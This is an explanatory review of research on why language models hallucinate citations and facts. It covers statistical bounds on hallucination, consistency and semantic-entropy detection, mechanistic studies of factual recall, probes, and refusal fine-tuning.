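Adam Kalai, Santosh Vempala and others have developed a statistical theory of why rare facts lead to errors. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) consider arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from a rule or pattern. They also assume that the model is calibrated, which roughly means that it generates each kind of information as often as that information occurs in real text. Training to predict text pushes a model towards calibration.

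Suppose the training text contains ten statements about birthdays. Four give Albert Einstein's birthday, four give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give the birthday of a different person, which appears nowhere else in the text. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how much is missing from a sample using the share of statements whose fact appears only once, which is 20% here. It suggests that about 20% of further birthday statements would contain facts not found in the text. A calibrated model must therefore devote about 20% of its birthday statements to birthdays it has never seen. Nearly all of these statements will be false, because the model has no basis for choosing the date and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for each person.

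Ten statements are far too few for the mathematical proof, which requires a large training set. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extend the theory to models that respond to questions and can answer "I don't know". In their setting, the following bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

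N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them whose question appears with an answer exactly once. E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how far the model is from calibrated. For birthdays, E is 364. If s is 20%, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the error rate is at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about s, so in large training sets the bound is close to the best possible.

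Simulations support the theory. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied the share of facts that appeared once in training, and the rate of false output rose roughly linearly with it. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the models less calibrated and in some cases halved their false output. However, the bound depends on its assumptions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of Kalai and Vempala's result guarantees nothing when the training set is large relative to the number of possible unseen statements. Another version avoids this by adding an assumption about how probable the unseen facts are.

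The theory applies less well to citations than one might expect. Kalai and Vempala argue that scholarly works rarely appear only once in training, since even an uncited paper tends to be listed on its authors' web pages and in several indexes. If s is close to zero, so is the minimum error rate that the bound implies. They conclude that inventing references is not statistically inevitable for models, and suggest that limited capacity may be the cause. Consistent with this, Niimi found that GPT-4.1 made errors in references to papers with thousands of citations.

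Kalai and colleagues instead attribute invented references to a poor model, meaning one that represents facts badly even though they were in its training text. Their more general result, which covers this case, uses a test set of statements, half of them true and half random plausible falsehoods. A statement is labelled valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff. When plausible falsehoods greatly outnumber truths and the model is calibrated, its error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in labelling. A model that labels 10% of references wrongly would therefore produce at least about 20% false ones, however often the real papers had appeared in training.

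Both results, like the analysis in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply to any network design because the proofs use only the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible outputs. They therefore cannot describe how a network arrives at a false reference. One network might blend weak traces of several papers, while another might switch to guessing when it finds no record. If both assigned the same probabilities, the theory would give the same bound for each.

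### From accuracy to mechanism

A gradual rise in accuracy could come from one process or two, as the example with two surnames illustrated. It also fits the separate-decision and field-by-field accounts. Niimi's interpretation changed from "a threshold where generalization shifts into memorization" in the 2025 version to a continuum with a "single underlying mechanism" in the 2026 version. But that mechanism is the uneven distribution of knowledge in the training text, which is a property of the data rather than part of the network.

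The references that mix true and false details are more informative than the curve. They made up 68 of Niimi's 100 references and 64 of the 141 references to real works in the study by Linardon and colleagues. Such references would be rare if a model either recalled a whole record or invented a whole reference, so these counts are good evidence against a single switch that operates on complete references. A switch could still operate on each field separately. For example, the model could recall the title and guess the page numbers.

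## Does a model behave differently when it is inventing a reference?

On average, a model does behave differently when it is inventing a reference. When researchers ask it the same question several times, its answers tend to agree if the work is real and differ if it is invented. Since 2023, researchers have used this difference to detect invented citations without looking anything up. There are exceptions in both directions, and they tell us more about the mechanism than the average does.

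### Asking a model about its own references

Agrawal and colleagues drew 200 topics at random from a standard classification of computer science. They asked GPT-4, ChatGPT, GPT-3 and three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta, for five existing titles on each topic, for a total of 1,000 titles per model. They labelled a title as invented if a Bing search for it in quotation marks returned nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with Bing on at least 99. GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, and the other models invented between 59.6% and 76.7%.

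The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles, without a search tool. For the direct question, they asked whether the work exists, ten times in each of three wordings, and used the share of "yes" answers as the score. The first wording was the question alone, the second added that a language model had produced the reference, and the third also included other references for comparison.

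The indirect question was who wrote the work. The researchers asked it three times in separate sessions, then showed the same model the answers in pairs and had it estimate how much the names overlapped, from 0 to 100%. The score was the average of these estimates. The idea comes from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and compare their accounts. The score measures agreement, not accuracy, so a model that gave the same wrong names three times would get the top score.

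For GPT-4, the best direct question did slightly better (AUROC 0.887) than the indirect question (0.878). The indirect question did better than the direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama model. Combining the two kinds gave the best results for every model. Neither kind worked well for GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama models.

Agrawal and colleagues found that a model can often tell its real titles from its invented ones. They infer that the fault may lie in how models generate text rather than in what they have learned. That is plausible, but the test comes after the title is complete, so it doesn't establish that the network used, or could have used, the same information while writing it.

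### Author lists that agree and author lists that scatter

One of their examples is the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". Asked three times for its authors, a model gave three different lists:

- Mark Braverman, Ankit Garg, Denis Pankratov and Omri Weinstein
- Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai
- Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff

No name appears twice. For *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, a real textbook, GPT-4 gave the same answer all three times. The natural explanation is that GPT-4 has a stored record of the real book, which produces the same answer each time, but has nothing to fix the answer for a work that doesn't exist.

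But each of the scattered lists of names is the byline of a real work in the field: "From Information to Exact Communication", "Efficient and Explicit Coding for Interactive Communication" and the textbook *Communication Complexity and Applications*. The model apparently recalled three real teams of authors and attached them to a title that none of them had used. This looks more like recall with too little information to choose between records than like invention from nothing.

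A single recall process can produce answers that agree when the stored information is strong and vary when it is weak, without a separate process for inventing them. In the earlier single-process example, stored evidence s raises the right author's score. If there are 50 possible authors who start out equally likely, two answers agree 2% of the time with no evidence, 28% at s = 4 and 97% at s = 8.

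The simplest two-process account also predicts agreement for recalled works and scatter for the rest, but it predicts little in between. Agrawal and colleagues list the overlap scores of 30 randomly chosen titles of each kind for two models, which allows a rough check:

| Titles | No overlap | Partial overlap | Full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, invented | 26 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4, real | 2 | 9 | 19 |
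| ChatGPT, invented | 23 | 6 | 1 |
| ChatGPT, real | 8 | 11 | 11 |

A third of the 60 real titles had partly overlapping author lists, which fits stored information of varying strength. This doesn't rule out two processes, because recall might succeed on two attempts and fail on the third. For another ten real titles, the author lists had no overlap. The model produced a real title but couldn't give a stable list of authors, as the field-by-field account would predict.

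### Semantic entropy

Comparing names is fairly easy, but two sentences can give the same answer in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, extended the consistency test to such answers. Their method samples several answers to a question, ten in most of their tests, and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model or a similar program judges. The method then computes

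semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of group c. In the simplest version this is just the share of the answers that fall into the group. If all ten answers mean the same, the entropy is 0. If they split into groups of five, three and two, it is 1.03, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy mainly on trivia, biomedical and arithmetic questions, not on citations. Averaged over 30 combinations of task and model, it predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from the exact wording and 0.698 for a method that asked the model whether its own answer was true.

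They use "confabulation" more narrowly than is usual for citations, to mean an answer that is wrong and arbitrary, in that it changes with the random numbers used in sampling. They attribute consistent errors to "different mechanisms", such as false statements in the training data. They drew this distinction in advance rather than finding it by examining the models.

One of their own examples suggests that arbitrary errors and correct answers can be very closely related. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly named the mutation KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly named G12D. If two answers have the same wording up to the last letter, the network has done the same computation for both, and they differ only because the program chooses a token at random. Different components of the network may still have raised the scores of the two letters.

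### Do the same references come back in a new run?

Newer studies repeat the original request instead of questioning a model about a title already generated. Naser ran each prompt three times on ten models. Of the citations that a model gave in only one run, 28.6% matched a real work, compared with 88.9% of those it gave in at least two. Agreement between models was an even better sign that a title was real. Real works made up 16.5% of the titles that only one model produced and 95.6% of those that three or more produced.

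Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in all 13 models of their GhostCite study, with real titles recurring more than invented ones. They measured stability as 1 minus the number of different titles divided by the total number of citations, so 100 citations with 49 different titles would score 0.51. GPT-5's real references scored about that, while its invented ones scored 0.04. GPT-5 is a good test case because about half its references were invented. False titles would have fewer chances to recur in a model that seldom invents them.

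Naser concludes that models retrieve real citations and sample invented ones from "a generative distribution over plausible strings". The percentages are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because repetition depends partly on which papers a model tends to name. The real titles that recurred most often in GhostCite were famous ones such as "U-Net". A model could reproduce the citation for a little-known paper perfectly and still name that paper in only one run out of three.

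Many of Naser's unmatched citations also resembled real works. On a matching scale from 0 to 100, 58.3% of them scored between 65 and 79, just under the cutoff for a confirmed match, and only 6% scored below 30. Naser describes the main error as "not invention but distortion", which fits noisy recall better than generation without any real source. If a model garbled one real title in three ways, a comparison of titles could count the results as three inventions.

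Invented citations also look slightly different from real ones. Naser trained a classifier on only the text of each citation, and it separated them with an AUROC of 0.876. The AUROC averaged 0.834 when Naser tested the classifier on citations from a model left out of its training data. Only 5% of the invented citations included "et al.", compared with 22% of the real ones, and they listed fewer authors on average. Part of the difference may come from the labels, because the matching score Naser used to assign them gave some weight to authors and year.

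### Recognising a false reference

If invention left a model with no usable sign of error, it should also be poor at judging references. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, gave 12 models 1,119 references, one at a time and without search. The models differed greatly in how many false references they caught and how many real ones they wrongly flagged:

| Model | False references flagged | Real references flagged |
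|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% |

The two Claude models did well, but DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged most of the real references as well as most of the false ones. Kim and colleagues made most of the false entries by altering real records, so the test measures how well a model recognises errors introduced by others, not references it invented itself. Some entries had placeholder authors or a future date, which a model can flag without knowing anything about the work. Most of the models also flagged too many papers published after their training data ended. This suggests that they treat unfamiliar references as false, as a detector based on the strength of stored information would.

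Xu and colleagues reported much worse results. They asked 13 models to judge whether 100 references from published papers were real. Half were, and the models averaged 38% accuracy even with search switched on. Guessing would give about 50%, so ignorance alone cannot explain the score. The choice of references or the handling of the answers may have lowered it.

How well a model recognises false versions of ordinary factual statements depends heavily on how the researcher asks. Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo make true sentences false by changing one key phrase, such as "Scotland" to "Ireland" in a sentence about a Scottish musician. The model recognised 21.9% of these sentences as false when it answered yes or no at once, but 58.2% when it first reasoned step by step. It also did better on more popular subjects.

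However, the model had written the false sentences on request, so they were not ordinary errors. When Kadotani and colleagues blanked out the false phrase and had the model fill the gap, it produced the same falsehood only 3.17% of the time. The study is therefore better evidence that reasoning helps models recall stored facts than that models can detect falsehoods they invent spontaneously.

A model's stated confidence is not a dependable guide either. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) asked 14 models 3,000 questions about things such as invented entities and events that happened after their training. Models that declined or hedged more often were not reliably better at matching their confidence to their accuracy.

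### False answers that stay the same

Comparing a model's answers across samples does not expose an invented reference when the model repeats the same error. GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman as its authors in response to all three of Agrawal and colleagues' indirect queries. Hillier and Lieberman wrote a real textbook, *Introduction to Operations Research*. GPT-4 probably repeated the false answer because the invented title was close to that of a work it had learned well.

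In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 random samples all have the same meaning as that answer. Such errors are common on short factual questions. Semantic entropy separated inconsistent errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, but for self-consistent errors the AUROCs were 0.36 to 0.54, around chance or below. The definition almost guarantees a drop of this kind, since answers that all have the same meaning have no semantic entropy.

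In the same study, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models got larger, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If both kinds came only from weak stored information, both should have become rarer in larger models. The self-consistent errors were also mostly particular to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. A misconception that is widespread in training text should affect both models, so it probably doesn't explain most of these errors. Probes trained on hidden states still detected them with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86, so some sign of the error can remain inside a model whose answers never vary.

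In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a looser test. They counted a wrong answer as a "delusion" if the model's confidence in it exceeded its average confidence in its correct answers. When they measured confidence by how often the model's sampled answers agreed, 20.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors on trivia questions were delusions, compared with 53.2% for the larger Llama 3.3 70B, which made fewer errors overall.

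A confident error might mean that the model had learned something false. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, tried to rule this out by selecting questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly. They then added text before each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and kept the cases in which the answer became wrong. In 10% to 40% of these errors, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

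Another of their introductions described a student named Bob who only needs to pass a test and is better off guessing than leaving a blank. A wrong answer from Bob is a plausible continuation of that story, so the model may have made some of these errors by imitating him rather than by failing to recall the answer. The child's request gives less reason to expect mistakes, but the model made confident errors there too.

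These findings show that a model is not always uncertain when it invents. They are also hard to reconcile with a single-process account in which every false answer comes from weak information, because Simhi and colleagues chose questions for which the model demonstrably had the right information. A broader single-process account can explain them if a prompt or a similar title leads the model to recall the wrong record, as seems to have happened with Hillier and Lieberman. A two-process account can also explain them if guesses can be stable when one answer is much more probable than the rest. The associated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues describe are obvious candidates for stable errors caused by recalling the wrong record, but repeated sampling cannot identify them, because a strong memory of the wrong work and a strongly favoured guess would each produce the same answer every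 time.

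## Do false answers follow the same internal route as true ones?

Some false answers follow the same internal route as true ones, but in the main study most did not. To tell a wrong memory from a favoured guess, researchers have to trace a model's computation from prompt to answer, which they have done for short factual prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". None of these experiments involved citations.

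### The three steps of recall

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete factual prompts. Each prompt names a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (being owned by), and the model supplies the answer (Apple). They used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly, and they describe recall as three steps.

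The first is enrichment, in which early feed-forward layers add information about the subject to the hidden state of its last token. To see what this hidden state contained, Geva and colleagues converted it into vocabulary scores, as the model does after its last layer, and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For Iron Man, these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the later layers, close to half of the 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off a run of early feed-forward layers at that position cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention there cut it by less than 30%.

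In the second step, attention carries information from the relation words to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces the answer. In the third, attention at that last token extracts the answer from the enriched subject. When the researchers stopped the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the relation words in earlier layers lowered the probability by 35% to 45%.

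For 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, attention in at least one layer added information to the last token that favoured the answer over every other token. In the subject's hidden state, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average out of roughly 50,000 tokens. Attention therefore selected the answer from many facts about the subject rather than just copying the most prominent one.

Cheang and colleagues divide the process slightly differently. In their second step, attention carries the subject's information to the last token, and in their third, the upper layers extract the answer from it. In both versions, a correct answer depends on an enriched subject and on attention from the last token to that subject.

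The details also vary between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran similar interventions on 17 models. In GPT and LLaMA models, the early feed-forward layers mattered most at the subject's last token. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention mattered more, although one of the three interventions did not show this. Researchers therefore need to test each family separately to establish whether true and false answers take the same route.

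### Failed enrichment and failed extraction

Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to false ones, using about 80,000 factual prompts and three models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. Yu, Cao and colleagues reasoned that a model would give a false answer if either enrichment or extraction failed.

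To distinguish these failures, they converted the output of each feed-forward layer at the subject's last token into vocabulary scores. If the true answer ranked in the top 1% of tokens in at least one layer, they inferred that the model had retrieved it but failed to extract it. Otherwise, they classed the error as an enrichment failure.

| Model | False answers | Enrichment failures | Extraction failures |
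|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 25,478 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia | 31,110 | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 23,831 | 67.3% | 32.7% |

An intervention by Yu and colleagues supported the division between enrichment and extraction failures. They added random noise to the subject until the model preferred the true answer, then swapped individual internal outputs between the noisy run and the original one. The outputs that mattered most came from lower feed-forward layers at the subject for enrichment failures, and from upper attention layers at the end of the prompt for extraction failures.

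The two kinds of failure also differed in how strongly the models linked the subject to each answer. In extraction failures, the subject had a strong link to the true answer (1.17 on Yu and colleagues' measure) and a stronger one to the false answer (1.69). In enrichment failures, both links were weaker (0.47 and 0.81). Yu and colleagues say the models were less certain when enrichment failed, but their averages show slightly more uncertainty in extraction failures.

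An extraction failure looks much like correct recall that ends with the wrong item. But the 1% cutoff probably makes these failures look more common than they are, because it admits 320 of Llama-2's tokens, and a word like "France" could be among them for the name of almost any European place.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) used a stricter test. The first token of the true answer had to score higher in the middle layers than up to eight other answers of the same kind, such as other birthplaces. In eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the true answer passed in 23% to 42% of failures. With a trained probe, the figure was 27% to 31%, compared with 10% to 15% for a control probe trained on random labels. The true answer seems to be present in some failures, but in far fewer than Yu and colleagues' figures for Llama-2 and Pythia suggest.

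Ruscio and Thompson then edited the final hidden state to support the true answer as strongly as it typically supported answers the model got right. In the same eight models, this made the right first token the top prediction in 83% to 92% of failures, while random edits of the same size almost never did. The edit supplied information about the right answer from outside, and it worked no better when the answer had been readable in the middle layers, so its success doesn't show that the model had nearly produced the right answer by itself. Even with the right first token, most full answers were still wrong.

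In a second experiment, the researchers found questions that a model answered correctly in one prompt format and wrongly in another. About three-quarters of the way through the layers, they copied the hidden state at the end of the successful prompt into the failing run, then let the remaining layers finish. The correct token ranked first in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the copied state came from a different question. There were only 18 to 45 such pairs of prompts per model, but the result fits the single-process account well, because the same late layers could produce a right or a wrong answer depending on the state they received.

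Errors that a model makes despite knowing the answer are also easier to correct by prompting than errors of ignorance. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) counted a model as knowing an answer if it gave that answer in all six attempts, and as ignorant if it never did. They then altered the prompts until the models got some known answers wrong. Adding an instruction to be factual and precise corrected 9% to 51% of these errors, but at most 3.2% of the errors of ignorance.

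### Obama and Chicago

Yu and colleagues tested whether the model had retrieved the true answer. Cheang and colleagues (Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, July 2026) tested how strongly the false answer depended on the subject. The two tests can give different results, because a model may have a strong but misleading association with a subject and no trace of the right answer.

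In their Obama example, a model could complete both "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because of his link with the city. They count the first answer as correct and the second as an associated hallucination, since he was born in Honolulu. However, Obama taught law in Chicago and studied elsewhere, so both completions are false. Their contrasting example is Brenda Johnston's supposed birthplace, Portland, which depends little on her name.

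Cheang and colleagues used 12,293 prompts, each asking for the father, mother, spouse or date of birth of a person listed in Wikidata, a public database. A typical prompt was "The name of the father of [person] is". They left out questions about places because a city, a state and a country could all be acceptable answers. They tested two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and always took the most probable token.

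After checking each answer against Wikidata, they ran the prompt again with attention to the subject's tokens blocked. If the model's output hardly changed, the answer did not depend much on who the subject was. They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities:

JS = ½ Σ P(t) log₂[P(t)/M(t)] + ½ Σ Q(t) log₂[Q(t)/M(t)]

P(t) is the probability of token t in the normal run, Q(t) is its probability with the subject blocked, and M(t) is the average of the two. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 if blocking doesn't change any token's probability and 1 if no token has a nonzero probability in both runs.

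Suppose a model gives Chicago a probability of 80% and two other cities 10% each. Blocking Obama's name lowers Chicago to 20% and raises the others to 40% each, a divergence of 0.28. For Brenda Johnston, the model might give Portland 40% and two other cities 30% each. Blocking her name might change these to 30%, 35% and 35%, a divergence of only 0.008.

Cheang and colleagues called a false answer "associated" if its divergence was above the average for true answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

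| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Unassociated hallucinations made up 84% of LLaMA's false answers and 86% of Mistral's.

### What associated hallucinations have in common with true answers

Cheang and colleagues next intervened on each part of the recall route in turn. They corrupted the subject's hidden states, blocked attention from the last token to the subject over five layers at a time, and corrupted the last token's hidden state. The interventions that strongly changed the output for true answers also strongly changed it for associated hallucinations, but all three had much weaker effects on unassociated hallucinations.

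In LLaMA, the norm (overall size) of the subject's hidden states was about the same for associated hallucinations as for true answers, and about 5% smaller for unassociated hallucinations in layers 10 to 15. This small difference is what one would expect if the model had learned less about those subjects. For unassociated hallucinations, attention in the middle layers also added less material from the subject to the last token.

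The last token's hidden states differed more clearly. Cheang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of these states within each group. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. In the early layers it was about 0.9 in every group, since the prompts share the same few templates. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.2 for true answers and associated hallucinations, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated ones. Information about a particular person seems to move the hidden state in a direction specific to that person. When the state receives little of this information, it stays close to the shared template, and the model spreads its probability over many possible names.

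The researchers divided the subjects into three groups by monthly views of their Wikipedia pages, as a rough measure of how often they appear in training text. In LLaMA, the least and most popular groups compared as follows:

| | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | 5% | 52% |
| Associated hallucinations | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 94% | 34% |

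Popular people had more true answers and also more associated hallucinations, which made up about 1% of the errors for the least popular people and 29% for the most popular. Even for the most popular people, unassociated hallucinations were more than twice as common.

Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) found in *Attention Satisfies* that Llama-2 models were more accurate when they paid more attention to the key words of a question. Cheang and colleagues present their results as a challenge to this finding, because attention to the subject was just as strong in associated hallucinations as in true answers. The two results may be compatible, because when most errors are unassociated, weak attention to the subject will still go with error on average. Strong attention would then show that a model is drawing on what it has learned about the subject, which makes a true answer more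 likely but doesn't guarantee one.

Repetition in training can create associations that favour a wrong answer as well as a right one. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) further trained three models on 50 pairs of fictional people who shared several facts. When the training text linked a shared fact more often to one person than to the other, the models became more likely to choose that person in questions that mentioned the fact. The effect was large in Ministral-3 and small in Llama-3.2.

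### Detecting them and training a model to refuse

If hidden states recorded whether an answer was true, a probe should detect both kinds of hallucination. Cheang and colleagues trained detectors on 1,000 true answers and 1,000 false ones of a single kind, and tested them on 200 of each. The AUROCs for LLaMA were:

| Information used by the detector | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
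| Subject's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Subject's popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views detected unassociated hallucinations almost as well as the probes did, even though they come from outside the model and contain no information about any particular answer. A probe could therefore score highly on these errors by detecting how familiar the subject is, not whether the answer is true. For associated hallucinations, popularity and answer probability were no better than chance. Mistral's last-token probe also did worse on associated hallucinations (0.63) than on unassociated ones (0.92).

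Repeated sampling was also worse at detecting associated hallucinations. Agreement among five sampled answers from LLaMA detected them with an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.84 for unassociated ones. Associated hallucinations are therefore probably one source of the false answers that models repeat from run to run.

The researchers also fine-tuned the models to refuse. One version of LLaMA learned to refuse 1,000 prompts that had produced unassociated hallucinations and to keep its answers to 1,000 prompts it had answered correctly. It then refused 82% of new prompts that led to unassociated hallucinations. A second version, trained the same way on associated hallucinations, refused only 33% of new prompts that led to associated hallucinations.

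The first version refused 56 of the 200 prompts for associated hallucinations (28%) and 59 of the 200 for true answers (29.5%), so training on unassociated errors did not help it distinguish misleading associations from correct ones. That training apparently taught the model to refuse when a subject was unfamiliar, which would fit the features for known entities that researchers have found in some models.

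Changing the prompt may reveal differences that are hard to see in a single run. Tong and colleagues studied questions that describe a person and offer two candidates. In one, the musician recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars. The second clue rules out Eric Clapton, so the correct answer is Rod Stewart, but the model chose Clapton, possibly because it linked him more strongly with the record label.

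In a set of two-option questions about scientists, blanking out one descriptive phrase shifted the model's preference about as much when its answer was right as when it was wrong, so the size of the shift couldn't identify errors. But when the most influential phrase was removed, the model often switched from a wrong answer to the right one, whereas it tended to become uncertain if its original answer was right. A detector based on these changes reached an AUROC of 0.910 on questions for which the model knew the relevant facts. This is a more favourable test than open recall, because the right answer is always one of the two options. Still, the results show that right and wrong answers can both depend on strong associations and respond differently when one of those associations is removed.

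### How far the labels shape the result

Cheang and colleagues used attention from the subject to sort the false answers, so they were bound to find that it matters for associated hallucinations. They acknowledge this, and offer the interventions on the subject and the last token as independent checks. The check on the subject is not fully independent, because information in the subject's hidden states can reach the end of the prompt only through attention. An answer that changes when attention to the subject is blocked will therefore usually change when the subject is corrupted.

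The last-token check is better, but it uses the same divergence measure, which may favour confident answers. If a model has already spread its probability over many names, blocking the subject tends to change its output less. The cutoff could therefore have selected confident errors as well as errors that depend on the subject. The popularity, detection and refusal results are stronger evidence because they were not used in the labelling.

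A model can depend on the subject's tokens without recalling facts about the subject. A person's name gives clues to their nationality, and so to the likely first name of their father or spouse. A model could use those clues for someone it had never encountered. But if models often did this, associated hallucinations should also have been common for obscure people, and they made up only 1% of answers in the least popular group.

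The strict cutoff also makes the associated group smaller. If five true answers had divergences of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the cutoff would be their average, 0.4, and three of the five would be under it. A false answer with a divergence of 0.3 would count as unassociated even though it depended on its subject more than most of those true answers did.

The 84% therefore means that most of LLaMA's errors depended on the subject less than an average true answer did, not that they were all pure guesses. As a group, the errors clearly relied less on the recall route. The claim that hallucination and recall share a mechanism holds at best for a minority of the false answers in this study.

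The hidden states of that minority still differed in some way from those of true answers. The last-token probe distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), which is well above chance.

A better probe might find a larger difference. Cheang and colleagues used the last token's hidden state from the final layer, but *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) reports that middle to later layers often work best and that the truth signal is strongest at the answer's own tokens. But part of the 0.69 may be unrelated to truth. Every associated hallucination was above the cutoff and many true answers were below it, so the probe could have separated some of them by how much they depended on the subject. Comparing associated hallucinations only with true answers above the cutoff would remove this difference.

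Unassociated hallucinations are consistent with both the two-process and single-process accounts. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) explains that a false answer can appear because a wrong association outweighs the right one, or because no part of the prompt is strongly associated with either answer. This description fits the single-process account.

Cheang and colleagues found weaker activity along the recall route in unassociated hallucinations, but they did not identify another route that produced these answers. The best evidence for another route is still Saynova and colleagues' finding, in different models, that guesses depended on late layers at the end of the prompt.

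It is also unclear how far the results extend to larger models. LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B have 8 and 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems probably have. Luo and colleagues found the two groups of probe predictions in 12 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. One group hardly changed even when the researchers removed the question. But this division concerns the information a probe uses to judge an answer, so it cannot confirm that large models produce associated and unassociated hallucinations in the same way as small ones.

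### Famous authors and obscure topics

These results may not extend to references, because every prompt asked for one fact about one named person. If they do, a request for papers by a famous author should produce relatively few errors, but a larger share of those errors should be associated. The model would tend to attach the author's real collaborators to the wrong paper or merge two of the author's titles, as GPT-4.1 may have done in its blended Goodfellow record. It would often repeat the same false details when asked again. Such references would be hard to detect with probes, and refusal training would not prevent many of them.

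When a topic is obscure, most errors should be unassociated with it. The model would fill in common surnames and a title typical of the field, and these details would change from one run to the next. Blocking attention to the topic would hardly change them, because they depend little on it. These references should be easier to detect and to train a model to withhold.

Real references would probably not divide so neatly, because a citation has no single subject. The request names a topic, but each surname and title word the model writes also becomes input for later tokens. On an obscure topic, a model might guess the surname of a well-known researcher and then correctly recall that person's usual co-authors. Something similar may have happened when Agrawal and colleagues asked who wrote an invented survey and got three real teams of authors. If researchers blocked attention only to the topic,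 those co-authors would look unassociated, even if they depended strongly on the surname before them.

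## Is there a separate decision about whether to answer?

In at least some models, the features that make the model answer or decline are partly different from those that supply the answer. Some of the features in the first group track whether a name is familiar. Researchers have changed these features to make models decline questions about famous people and invent facts about unknown ones. Nearly all the evidence comes from short factual questions, but one case involves a request for a paper.

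### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

A single number in a hidden state usually has no clear meaning on its own, partly because a network represents more concepts than it has numbers. Researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that rewrites a hidden state x as a sum of features:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, a fixed list of numbers as long as the hidden state. Each a is the feature's activation, which is zero or positive and changes from token to token, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

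(size of the reconstruction error)² + λ × (number of active features)

where λ sets how heavily extra features count against it. The result is "sparse" because only a few features are active for any one token. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, used an autoencoder with 32,768 features that describes each hidden state of 2,048 numbers with just 50 of them.

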